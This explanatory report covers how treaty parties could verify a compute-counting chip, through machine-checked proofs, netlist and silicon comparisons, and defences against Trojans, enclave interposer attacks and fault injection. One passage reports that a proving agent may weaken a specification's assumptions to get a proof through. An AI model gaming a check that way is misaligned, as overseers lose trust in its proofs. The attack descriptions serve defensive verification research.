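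A proof assistant therefore gives a rival the least code to trust. The difference is smaller for a chip that only counts and compares, since its RTL is short enough to audit and it may need just one declassification. Some model checkers can produce certificates that other programs verify, as in lowRISC's proof for Ibex, so the rival doesn't have to trust the model checker.

### Proofs written by AI

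Machine-checked proofs used to be rare because people had to write them. Zhang et al. (2026) report in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* that seL4's 8,700 lines of C come with about 200,000 lines of proof. In February 2026, their AI system proved about half of the seL4 theorems they tested it on. AI systems have since written much larger proofs. Trail of Bits reports that Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of Lean, far too many to review by hand.

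This ability has reached systems software. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, describes how a general-purpose AI converted the zlib compression library to Lean and proved it correct. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), ordinary coding agents wrote whole Coq proofs and did better than specialised proving systems. A presentation from Lean (2026) quotes Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's SymCrypt cryptographic library: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

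In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA*, Lee and Kang (2026) proved in Rocq that a design with any number of out-of-order cores follows a RISC-V specification. AI agents wrote most of the proofs, while the researchers designed the initial specifications, invariants and hardware. The theorem does not cover caches or timing leaks.

Hickey's project got as far as submitting a chip design for manufacture. In five weeks, one researcher directed five AI agents that produced a verified compiler, the software to run on the chip and a RISC-V processor. No human wrote RTL or reviewed a proof. However, only 288 of the 902 one-bit storage cells in the first submitted design came from descriptions that Lean's kernel had checked, and the agents wrote RTL for the rest. Hickey's claim that the kernel made it impossible for an incorrect proof to enter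 the record is too strong, because Lean's developers fixed the July kernel bug during those same weeks. A proof written in good faith would be unlikely to trigger that bug.

#### Cheap proofs and the specification bottleneck

These results support Dalrymple's (2025) prediction in *flexHEG* that AI would make formal verification much cheaper. Hickey now considers verification economical for ordinary development. Hickey partly agrees with the common objection that the work just moves to the specification, since people still have to say what they want and understand what the AI has proved.

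Letting an AI agent write the specification as well would be risky. In *CircuitProver* (2026), an agent turns a description in ordinary language into a formal specification, then tries to prove that the circuit meets it. If a proof fails, the agent may "adjust assumptions". That could repair an honest mistake, but it could also make the theorem easier to prove by excluding the case in which the chip leaks. Hickey's method forbids agents from weakening a statement to get a proof. Treaty parties could enforce the same rule by approving the specification before anyone starts the proof, then checking the finished proof against their own copy of the specification.

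The translation from RTL into a proof assistant's language also needs checking, because an error there would produce a valid proof about the wrong circuit. *Rtl2lean* (2026) uses AI to help with the translation.

For a small treaty chip, the proof probably no longer takes the most work. Agreeing on the specification will take longer, because AI cannot decide for two governments what counts as computing work or when a reporting period ends. Faster proofs would still help the negotiators, because if they changed the specification late in the talks, engineers might produce a new proof in days or weeks instead of years.

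### Opening the design

The inspector cannot do any of these checks unless the host hands over the design. Sharing the design could expose commercial secrets, and it would show the inspector's intelligence services which parts the proof does not cover. If the treaty functions were built into a leading AI chip, the host might have to reveal much of that chip as well.

A separate chip that only counts and compares would reveal much less. The parties could base it on an open-source processor such as Ibex, which both can study before negotiations begin. The chip's signing key can stay secret even if everything else is public. Open designs also make it easier for outsiders to contribute. For example, the verification of CHERIoT-Ibex began as an undergraduate's third-year project, according to the University of Oxford.

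A host that still wanted to protect its design could let the inspector read it only in a guarded room, on the host's computers. But then the inspector could not check the proof on its own machines, and the host's computers could display a false result. If the host instead shared the RTL and the proof but withheld the chip's layout, the inspector could check the theorem but would have little to compare with the manufactured chip.

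## Matching the manufactured chip to the proved design

A theorem about the treaty chip applies to its RTL, which is a text file. The inspector gets a piece of silicon in a sealed box, after the design has passed through design software, a factory and several couriers. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists two separate things that the user of a secure chip has to trust: that the design is secure, and that the factory made that design.

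### Checking each stage against the last

Brotz's framework checks each stage against the last trusted one. It begins by comparing the RTL with the agreed requirements and ends with the chip running at the host's site. A host could instead present the finished device for a single comparison with the requirements, but Brotz expects that to be harder and to leave more doubt.

In an exact comparison, the inspector already has a trusted copy and checks that the new item matches it bit for bit. This works for software or a configuration file, where the inspector can compare short fingerprints of the two files. A functional comparison is necessary when no trusted copy exists yet. The same RTL can produce many different correct netlists, depending on the design software and its settings, so the inspector has to check that the netlist does what the RTL does. Once a netlist has passed, the parties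 can keep it as the trusted copy for later exact comparisons.

A functional comparison leaves some doubt even when it succeeds, while an exact comparison leaves very little. Brotz wrote in 2019 that many of the tools for functional comparison were still research projects or did not exist. Machine-checked proofs now provide one of the missing tools, a way to compare RTL with requirements.

Brotz proposes grading each comparison method by its sensitivity (the share of faithful outputs it accepts) and its specificity (the share of altered outputs it rejects). To measure specificity, one organisation adds or removes parts of a circuit before the layout step, and a second, unaware of the changes, compares the layout with the original netlist.

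Suppose tests of this kind gave the following (invented) results for the treaty chip:

| Comparison | Specificity | Altered outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| RTL with requirements | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Netlist with RTL | 99% | 1% |
| Layout with netlist | 98% | 2% |
| Silicon with layout | 90% | 10% |

An accidental fault equally likely to enter at any of the four steps would get through about 3.3% of the time, the average of the last column. A dishonest host would choose the last step, where its change has a 10% chance of going undetected. The first three comparisons are made before that change exists, so improving the netlist check to 99.99% would not reduce the host's chance. A second, independent check of the silicon that also caught 90% of changes would reduce the chance at that step to 1%. The host would then choose the layout step, where its chance is 2%.

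Methods that are too sensitive might lead the inspector to accuse an innocent host. If each of the four methods wrongly rejected 2% of faithful outputs, about 8% of chips that match the design would fail at least one.

### From RTL to netlist

One way to trust a netlist is to prove that the compiler that produced it is correct for every design. *Formal Verification of Hardware Synthesis* (2013) proves this for a compiler from Fe-Si, a small hardware language, to RTL. *A Formally Verified Procedure for Width Inference in FIRRTL* (2026) covers the step in another hardware compiler that works out how many bits a signal needs when the engineer hasn't specified a width. An error in that step could give the treaty chip's total 39 bits instead of 40, so that it would return to zero at half the intended value.

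Proved compilers are still rare. *Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++* (2026) cites Lutsig, Lööw's proved compiler for Verilog, and a 2020 study by Herklotz and Wickerson of bugs in ordinary synthesis tools.

The usual alternative is to leave the compiler unproved and check each netlist it produces, a method called equivalence checking. The tool matches every register in the RTL to storage cells in the netlist. For each matched pair, a solver looks for any combination of stored values and inputs that would make the two store different values in the next cycle. If no such combination exists, and the outputs also agree, the two circuits will behave identically in every cycle as long as they start in the same state. The check starts from the RTL file, so it doesn't cover the unproved program that prints Granite's design as SystemVerilog.

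Matching the registers is often the difficult part, because synthesis software removes, merges and moves them to make the circuit faster or smaller. In *Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance*, Cahill, Hutchings and Goeders (2021) built a 32-bit counter that only blinked a light. After the design software optimised away one storage cell, a commercial equivalence checker could no longer match the two versions.

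Mannos, Michnovicz and colleagues at Sandia tried to skip the intermediate steps in *Assured Trust Through RTL to GDS Formal Equivalence*. They extracted a netlist from the mask data, the final geometric patterns that a factory uses to print a chip, and compared it directly with the RTL. The extracted netlist has no signal names, so the checker has to match registers by their connections and behaviour. This approach removes the need to trust the synthesis or layout software.

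Researchers tried three commercial equivalence checkers on four designs with 547 to 8,627 registers. One checker succeeded on all four designs, another on one, and the third on none of the three it was tried on. Only one netlist came from real mask data, and the researchers disguised the other three to look like extracted netlists. The largest design was a production chip, probably much bigger than a chip that only counts and compares.

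### From netlist to FPGA configuration

Instead of manufacturing a custom chip, the parties could use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a general-purpose chip sold blank. Its owner loads a configuration file, called a bitstream, which connects the chip's ready-made logic into the desired circuit.

The vendor's software that produces the bitstream is normally secret, and so is the format of the file. As Cahill and colleagues point out, an employee of the software company could plant a back door, a bug could expose an internal signal, malware could replace part of the software on the designer's computer, or someone could alter the finished file. They tested three ways to check the result:

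- An engineer fixes the position and wiring of a sensitive module in advance, then checks that every setting in the finished design is the same.
- An engineer synthesizes the module in advance, tells the vendor's software not to modify it, and runs an equivalence checker on the result.
- Open-source software turns the finished bitstream back into a netlist, and an equivalence checker compares the whole circuit with the original.

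All three methods caught malicious changes that the researchers had planted. The first two depend on the vendor's software to report accurately what it built, so they would miss a change made to the bitstream afterwards. Checking the bitstream itself avoids this problem, but it worked only with open-source synthesis software and a checker meant for FPGAs, and only on one family of small FPGAs whose file format outsiders had deciphered. Cahill and colleagues caution that equivalence checkers can't handle modern FPGA designs with millions of gates, though that limit would matter less for a small treaty circuit.

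McKendrick, Faulkner and Goeders (2023), at the same university, later proposed a way to prove that a bitstream matches its netlist (*Assuring Netlist-to-Bitstream Equivalence using Physical Netlist Generation and Structural Comparison*). Commercial tools now cover the whole path from source code to bitstream. *Securing Custom Computing Devices* (Graf, 2025) describes one program that compares the source code with the netlist and another that compares the netlist with the bitstream. Graf heads the company that makes the second program, so treaty parties would want to run their own blind tests of its specificity.

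*DoD Microelectronics* (2023), the US National Security Agency (NSA) guidance for military FPGAs, also recommends reproducible builds. For a treaty, the host and inspector would each compile the same source code on their own computers, using the same software and settings, then compare the two bitstreams bit for bit. A match would show that neither side's computer had added anything on its own. It would not reveal a back door in the vendor's software, because the back door would add the same circuit to both bitstreams. The NSA lists that as a separate threat.

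### Choosing the kind of chip

Sandia and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) have studied which kind of processor an inspector could most easily authenticate. The processor is often the most complex part of treaty equipment and so may be the hardest to authenticate (Brotz and Hymel, 2016, *Framework for Evaluating Authentication Methods for Treaty-Related Processor Systems*). With two colleagues from AWE, Brotz and Hymel ranked processor options by cost and by "extraneous functionality", meaning anything the chip can do that the treaty doesn't need (*Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems*, 2016).

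| Option | Extraneous functionality | Cost | What the inspector has to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom chip | least | highest | the silicon with the agreed layout |
| FPGA | between the two | between the two | the bitstream with the netlist, and the blank chip with the vendor's design |
| General-purpose processor | most | lowest | the software with its source code, and the processor with the vendor's design |

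In *FPGA Authentication Methods* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2017), the two laboratories then examined the middle option. The paper focuses on authenticating equipment that the host provides, but says its conclusions will probably also apply to certifying equipment that the inspector provides.

An FPGA needs checking for as long as it is in use, because someone could load a different bitstream after an inspection. Sandia National Laboratories' patent *Field programmable gate array bitstream verification* (2019) describes a small verifier circuit that the designer includes in the bitstream. The FPGA and an external device share a key and use it to generate matching sequences of numbers. If the sequences differ, the FPGA is not running the approved configuration. The inspector doesn't have to read out the configuration, but the method helps only if an altered bitstream also disturbs the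 verifier circuit.

Inspectors can also test a programmed FPGA with artificial inputs. *FPGA Authentication* describes a student project at Sandia in which Hurd and Ott replaced a radioactive source and two neutron detectors with a cheap single-board computer that imitated the detectors' signals. The computer could easily simulate unusual events, such as a source moving sharply up or down. Like other tests, this one could still miss a Trojan that activates only on a secret signal.

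*The Integrity of FPGA Designs* (Graf, Harper and Lerner, 2012) acknowledges that a blank FPGA raises the same problem as a custom chip. *Enhanced Independent Functional Testing of Xilinx FPGAs* (Haroldsen, French and colleagues, 2019) presents tests that exercise all of the programmable logic and wiring to find connections stuck at 0 or 1. These tests can expose worn or counterfeit chips, but they could miss a Trojan elsewhere on the chip that behaves normally during testing.

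FPGAs have one advantage over custom chips. On the mailing list of Cryptech, an open-hardware project, Warren Kumari suggested that the manufacturer can't easily target an FPGA's sensitive logic because it can't predict which block will hold it. Johansson (2014), in *nasty attack vector to consider*, welcomed the idea. Treaty parties could strengthen this defence by buying the FPGAs before choosing the circuit's position at random. However, the circuitry that loads the bitstream is always in the same place, so the manufacturer could still target that.

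An FPGA is attractive for a small counting chip when the parties can buy blank FPGAs from a supplier neither side controls. If they can't, a custom chip is easier to examine, because they can share its full layout and compare the silicon with that layout.

### From layout to silicon

Flow tracking can find a Trojan in the RTL or netlist but not one that a factory adds, so the parties need to examine the chip itself. The best public test of such an examination is a blind comparison by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). Moos had four chips manufactured from his own designs. The researchers could not alter the finished silicon, so Moos altered the design files instead, and colleagues searched for differences between the files and the chips without knowing what or where they were, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023).

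The searchers ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, destroying the chip, and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. This layer contains the standard cells, small ready-made circuits such as AND gates that a factory supplies as a library. Software then aligned the photographs with the layout, cropped out the image of each cell and compared it with others of the same type.

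Each chip differed from its altered design file in ten places. Four had logic cells where the file showed only filler, and six had a different type of cell from the one in the file. The nanometre figures in the results refer to generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean newer generations.

| Process | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
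|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the newest chip, where a single speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. Ten changes per chip is a small sample. A method that missed a quarter of such changes would still find all ten about 6% of the time.

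#### Cells that look the same

Three years later, another team that included Moos re-examined the photographs in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026). They located the vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and compared their pattern in each cell with an average pattern for that cell type. They found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first team had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip but rose from 6 to over 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, because the software misidentified other bright spots as vias. The researchers therefore recommend using this method together with the earlier one.

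They also found that some cells with different functions have identical via patterns, so better photographs of this kind won't tell them apart. Most of these pairs are opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The 28 nm library had five such pairs, and the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one each. The 65 nm library had no exact matches, but some pairs came close.

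Dorschel and colleagues laid out two versions of the Ibex processor and swapped a few cells for their lookalikes. Two swaps at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They did not manufacture these chips. A program that tried a forbidden operation would quickly expose the swaps, but a Trojan that waited for a signal would need many more of them.

The remedy adds little to the chip's area if the designers apply it before manufacture. Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use any of the nine cell types in the five 28 nm pairs, and the processor's area grew by just 0.013%. A factory could still insert one of these cells, but the design would no longer contain a lookalike for that cell to replace. Treaty parties could add this rule to the agreed design. They could also choose an older process such as 90 nm, since the chip doesn't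 need to be fast.

#### Changes below the wiring

All of these results assume that an attacker swaps one library cell for another, but a factory can also change the dopants, the small amounts of other elements added to silicon to give it the right electrical properties. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* that changing only the dopants can make a circuit malfunction while all its wiring looks correct. One of their two case studies was a random number generator, which many security chips use to make keys.

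Becker and colleagues assumed that a change to a chip's dopants would be invisible under a microscope. A year later, in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) used electron and ion beams to make dopant types visible on a special test chip, with a technique from the analysis of failed chips. Dorschel and colleagues expect that uniformly good images of this kind would be expensive and difficult to obtain for a whole chip, so a factory could still make such a change in the hope that nobody will inspect for it.

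Electrical tests are cheaper and leave the chip intact. An engineer can, for example, measure a chip's power consumption and compare it with that of a chip known to be good. Becker (2013), in a talk on the dopant result, pointed out the difficulty of getting a good chip. Treaty parties could measure several chips before destroying and imaging them, then use those measurements as the reference. But normal differences between chips could hide the effect of a small, mostly idle Trojan.

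### Choosing which chips to destroy

A clean image shows that the imaged chip was sound, but imaging destroys that chip. The chip in service is a different one, and the host might have altered only that one or swapped it after delivery. Altering a few chips in a batch is harder than altering all of them, because the factory prints many copies from one set of masks, but a state could do it. The NSA's guidance describes nation-state attacks that affect "only a subset of systems".

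The destroyed chips provide some evidence about the chip put into service because that chip is selected at random. Suppose the factory delivers 20 chips and the treaty needs one. The parties number them from 0 to 19 and put them under joint seal. Each party secretly writes down a number, and they reveal both at once. If the numbers are 13 and 11, the sum is 24, and the remainder after dividing by 20 is 4, so chip 4 goes into service and laboratories destroy the other 19. Neither party can control the result if the other chooses its number at random. Cryptographers call this kind of procedure "cut and choose".

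If the host altered one chip, the draw has a 1 in 20 chance of selecting it for service. If the host altered two or more, at least one is among the destroyed chips. Assuming the laboratories can recognise the alteration, the host's best chance of success is therefore 5%.

That assumption matters because random selection can't make up for imaging that can't detect a particular change, no matter how many chips are sampled. If the host altered all 20 chips with lookalike cells, the laboratories could pass all 19 samples and the last chip would still be bad.

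Destroying nearly every chip also becomes impractical when a treaty needs many of them. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that the strongest inspection methods need expensive equipment and skilled analysts, so laboratories usually apply them only to small samples or suspicious parts. Suppose the parties make 1,100 chips, destroy 100 at random and install the rest:

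| Altered chips among the 1,100 | Chance that the sample contains none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 50 | under 1% |

Random sampling is therefore good at catching a host that must alter many chips to cheat, but poor at catching one that needs to alter only a few. If a single chip counts all the work in a large data centre, altering that chip could be enough. The parties could make cheating harder by giving each site several chips and requiring their outputs to match, so that the host would have to alter all of them.

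The inspector also has to know that the installed chip is the one the draw selected. Bellemare describes circuits called physical unclonable functions, which turn tiny manufacturing variations into a fingerprint that even the factory can't predict or copy. An inspector could record each chip's fingerprint before the draw and check it again at the site. Bellemare cautions that researchers have broken some designs and that the others' security limits need more study.

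A chip can also be inspected without removing it from the finished product. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, uses a modified digital camera to photograph chips through their backs. The method can distinguish features about a micron across. The average cell on Puschner and colleagues' 28 nm chip covered about 0.7 square microns, so an inspector using this camera could notice a missing or extra block of circuitry but not a single swapped gate.

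## Physical attacks that the proofs leave out

A treaty chip operates in the host's building, where the host's engineers can measure it, heat it, shine a laser at it or cut it open. None of this contradicts the proof, which is about the chip's RTL, where each wire is either 0 or 1 and settles once per clock cycle. The physical wire is a strip of metal whose voltage takes time to change, and each change draws current, gives off heat and emits faint radio waves. Transistors also respond to temperature, supply voltage and light. The proof leaves out all of these quantities.

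For example, the totals 0 and 549,755,813,887 are both below the limit of 800 billion. Writing the first into a cleared 40-bit register changes none of its cells, while writing the second changes 39 of them. The chip's outputs are the same in every cycle, so it satisfies the two-run property, but someone measuring its power draw may be able to tell the totals apart.

### What each attack breaks

Physical attacks read secrets, cause errors or tamper with connections, and each of these breaks a different assumption of the proof.

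| Attack | Examples | Assumption it breaks | What a host could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading secrets | measuring power, radio emission, heat or light; touching a wire with a probe | an observer sees only the outputs named in the theorem | the chip's signing key |
| Causing errors | disturbing the voltage, clock or temperature; aiming a laser at a transistor | every register takes the value that the RTL gives it | a false "below" with a valid signature |
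| Tampering with connections | altering what passes between the chip and its memory or sensors | memory and the outside world behave as the proof's models describe | a total that is out of date or incomplete |

The inspector could also try to read secrets, for instance with a receiver carried into the building on a visit.

A single flipped bit can be enough to falsify the answer. If the total is 900 billion, its highest binary digit is a 1 that stands for 549,755,813,888. A disturbance that flips this digit to 0 just before the comparison leaves 350,244,186,112, so the chip answers "below" and puts a valid signature on the false answer.

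The host is also much better placed than an ordinary attacker. A thief with a stolen security key has one device and perhaps little time, while the host has a laboratory, the design files and as many copies of the chip as it can make or buy. It can destroy fifty copies while developing an attack, then tamper with the installed chip only once. A chip that signs one report a day gives the host only 365 signatures a year to measure, but a copy can produce millions, using keys that the host chose.

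### Attacks on commercial enclaves

Recent attacks on commercial enclaves show that physical attacks have become cheap. A server's main memory is in separate modules, so the processor encrypts whatever an enclave stores there. The attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone watching the connection between processor and memory could learn which memory addresses an enclave was using. The equipment was thought to cost about $170,000.

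That estimate turned out to be far too high. *TEE.fail*, a conference poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes an interposer that a hobbyist can build for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the Battering RAM attack, put its cost at less than 50 euros. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 of parts for the newest device, excluding labour and research.

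In the table, DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory, and SEV-SNP is AMD's counterpart to Intel's TDX.

| Attack | Reported | Cost | Products affected | Guarantee lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | October 2025 | under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | protected memory is private and unaltered |
| WireTap | October 2025 | up to $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | cryptographic keys stay secret |
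| TEE.fail | October 2025 | under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5; Nvidia's confidential computing indirectly | keys stay secret, including those behind Intel's attestation |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | memory is up to date; on TDX, attestation is genuine |

The details of WireTap come from Underhill's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (2025) and Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025). Keysight gives a single cost range of $50 to $1,000 for WireTap and Battering RAM.

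These attacks need little physical access. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail takes three minutes and requires control of the operating system's kernel. DDRop needs one brief visit to install the board, and the attacker does everything else in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that the attacker might be a rogue technician, someone who intercepts the server in transit, or a government that compels access. A treaty host already controls the building, the staff and the operating system.

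TEE.fail would do the most damage to a treaty. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine and used it to sign false attestations. They also passed Nvidia's check while running AI workloads with no protection. A host could therefore extract a key from one server in its own laboratory and use it to forge reports about a data centre that inspectors guard well. Inspectors could prevent this by accepting attestations only from processors on a list, but they would then have to protect every processor on it.

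DDRop drops some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. The old data still decrypts correctly, so nothing looks wrong. If the counting program added a day's work to its total, that addition could be lost. On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues also made a virtual machine containing a back door pass attestation as a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that reading another customer's memory worked only in TDX's default mode. The forged attestation, which is the result a cheating host would want, also worked in the stronger optional mode.

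#### The vendors' replies

Intel and AMD both told SecurityWeek that Battering RAM falls outside their threat models because it requires physical access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a short security notice, takes the same position on the later attack of that name and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 server processors as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation.

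This is consistent with what the companies promised, but many customers use enclaves because they don't want to trust whoever runs the machine. Treaty parties would be in the same position. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will concentrate on TDX, but that won't help because TEE.fail and DDRop both defeat TDX.

One underlying weakness is that these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer can recognise repeated values. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that fixing this requires changing the encryption circuits inside the processor. Intel's older SGX for consumer computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up this variation to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, and has indicated that it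 can't fix current processors with an update.

A dedicated treaty chip needs far less than a terabyte of memory, so it can keep its program, its key and a 40-bit total on the chip itself, leaving no memory connection to tap. A host could still drop or replay measurements on the cables between the chip and its sensors. If each sensor numbers its measurements and adds a code computed with a secret key, the chip will detect a missing or repeated measurement, and the host will have to attack the sensor instead.

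### Masking

Formal methods can cover some physical attacks if the model includes a simplified version of the physics. The best-developed example is masking, which protects secrets from power and radio measurements by splitting each secret bit into random shares.

To mask a bit *s*, the chip draws a random bit *r* and stores two shares, *r* and *s* ⊕ *r*, where ⊕ means XOR (1 if the two bits differ). The shares differ if *s* is 1 and match if *s* is 0. Each share on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever *s* is.

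Proofs about masking use the probing model. In its simplest form, the attacker picks one wire and reads it on every run. The circuit is secure if, for every choice of wire, the wire's values have the same probabilities whatever the secrets are. This is the two-run comparison applied to probabilities instead of exact outputs. More shares can protect against more probes. For example, three shares can resist an attacker who reads two wires at once.

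The difficulty is computing with shares without ever bringing them together. Suppose a chip needs *a* AND *b*, where *a* has shares *a0* and *a1*, and *b* has shares *b0* and *b1*. Two letters side by side again mean AND, so the answer is

*a0 b0* ⊕ *a0 b1* ⊕ *a1 b0* ⊕ *a1 b1*.

If the circuit combines the first two terms, it puts *a0* AND *b* on a wire. That wire is always 0 when *b* is 0, and is 1 half the time when *b* is 1, so an attacker who averages enough runs learns *b*. The usual remedy adds a fresh random bit *z* and produces the answer as two new shares:

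*c0* = *a0 b0* ⊕ (*a0 b1* ⊕ *z*)

*c1* = *a1 b1* ⊕ (*a1 b0* ⊕ *z*)

The two copies of *z* cancel when someone combines the shares, and no single wire now depends on *a* or *b*.

Real signals also arrive at slightly different times, so if *z* is late, the *c0* wire can briefly carry the unprotected value. The robust probing model allows for this by assuming that one probe on a wire reveals every signal that has fed into it since the last register. A probe on *c0* then reveals both *b0* and *b1*, which together give *b*. Engineers solve this by storing each bracketed term in a register, so that it settles before the circuit uses it.

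Design software can also undo the protection. Without those registers, it might rewrite *c0* as *a0* (*b0* ⊕ *b1*) ⊕ *z*, which saves a gate and gives the same output. An equivalence checker would accept the change, although one wire now carries *b* unmasked. The parties should check masking on the final netlist, even if they already checked it on the RTL.

#### Masked programs on real processors

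*Controller Datapath Aware Verification of Masked Hardware Generated via High Level Synthesis* (2026) describes several verification tools. REBECCA uses a SAT solver to check masked circuits, VERICA covers measurements and faults together, and CoCo checks masked software on a processor's netlist. The paper's main criticism is that these tools assume data always takes a fixed path through the circuit. When a controller chooses among several paths, the tools have to allow for runs that can never happen, which can cause false alarms.

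Software needs checking on the netlist because a processor can recombine shares that the program keeps apart. If a program loads *r* into a register and then loads *s* ⊕ *r* into the same register, the stored bit changes exactly when *s* is 1, and the power used depends on whether the bit changes. The instruction set does not describe this effect, so a programmer reading the code could easily miss it.

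*aLEAKator* (2025) presents a tool that checks masked encryption programs on five small processor cores, including Ibex and a version of Ibex that CoCo's developers modified to leak less. The researchers left out programs that needed more than 512 bytes of the modified Ibex's protected memory, because expanding that memory to 4,096 bytes would have doubled the core's gate count. A counting program might fit in 512 bytes, but the software of Athalye's certificate signer would be much harder to fit.

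#### Where measurement goes beyond the model

A proof of security against one probe doesn't rule out a power attack, because power consumption combines the activity of many wires. Suppose each of the two shares of *s* draws one unit of power when it is 1 and none when it is 0. The total is then either 0 or 2 when *s* is 0, and always 1 when *s* is 1. The average is 1 in both cases, but the total varies only when *s* is 0, so an attacker can find *s* from the variation.

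On a real chip, thousands of other wires add noise, so the attacker needs many more measurements than for an unmasked chip, and extra shares increase the number further. Masking therefore makes the attack harder but not impossible, which is less reassuring against a state that can practise on copies of the chip. Neighbouring wires also affect one another electrically in ways that the usual model omits, so the parties would have to measure manufactured chips as well as check the proof.

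Masking has another drawback for a treaty chip. It requires a constant supply of fresh random bits, so the chip would need a random number generator, which a factory could weaken by altering its dopants. Athalye's certificate signer does without one. Two parties might reasonably omit masking and rely on good shielding, particularly if the chip signs only once a day.

### Proving resistance to faults

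Engineers protect against induced errors by adding redundancy. The treaty chip could keep two copies of the total and raise an alarm if they differ, but an attacker could avoid the alarm by flipping the same bit in both copies.

A fault-resistance proof sets a limit, *k*, on the number of simultaneous faults. It shows that for every input and every choice of up to *k* faulty gates, the circuit either gives the right answer or detects the fault. The number of cases grows quickly with *k*. In a circuit with 10,000 gates, there are 10,000 ways to choose one faulty gate, about 50 million ways to choose two and about 167 billion ways to choose three, not counting different inputs or clock cycles.

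*SAT-based Formal Fault-Resistance Verification of Cryptographic Circuits* (2023) proves that verifying fault resistance is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper's method first removes gates that don't need separate treatment, then translates the problem into a formula for a SAT solver. In the paper's comparison, an earlier tool called FIVER failed to finish 23 of the 48 tasks within the limit of 24 hours per task. The tasks involve encryption circuits, and even a single protected round of AES can take more than 24 hours to verify.

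Larger designs have to be checked in parts. *SYNFI* (2022) analyses modules of OpenTitan before manufacture, using the netlist that the project's own design tools produced. Single faults could break the security of OpenTitan's AES module. The other modules in the study withstood or detected at least one fault.

The choice of *k* is a guess about the attacker's equipment. An aimed laser might disturb one transistor, while a dip in the supply voltage can affect a whole region of the chip, including both copies of the total. A proof for *k* = 2 does not apply to such a dip. Sensors could shut the chip down when the voltage or temperature leaves its normal range, but the parties would have to test those sensors in a laboratory.

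### Enclosures, guards and shielding

Proofs cover only simplified versions of a few physical attacks, so the parties also have to keep people away from the chip and find out if someone reaches it. Opening a tamper-evident enclosure leaves a mark that an inspector can find later, while a tamper-responding enclosure has sensors that detect the intrusion and trigger the device to erase its keys or disable itself.

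In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification, provided nobody can tamper with many devices undetected. They call for a tamper response when a device must also enforce limits on future use, because by then a state may no longer care about being caught.

Tamper evidence alone seems risky for a chip that holds a signing key. If inspectors visit every 90 days and the host extracts the key on the first day, it can send false reports until the next visit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale computing as thousands of AI chips running for several months, so 90 days could cover a good part of a forbidden project. If the chip erased the key at the first sign of intrusion, the reports would at least stop.

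A tamper response can cause disputes because an earthquake or a clumsy technician could set it off, leaving the inspector with a dead chip and no proof of what happened. A host could also break a chip deliberately to avoid monitoring for a few days, then claim it was an accident. The agreement would need to state how quickly inspectors can replace a failed chip and what the host must do with its computers in the meantime.

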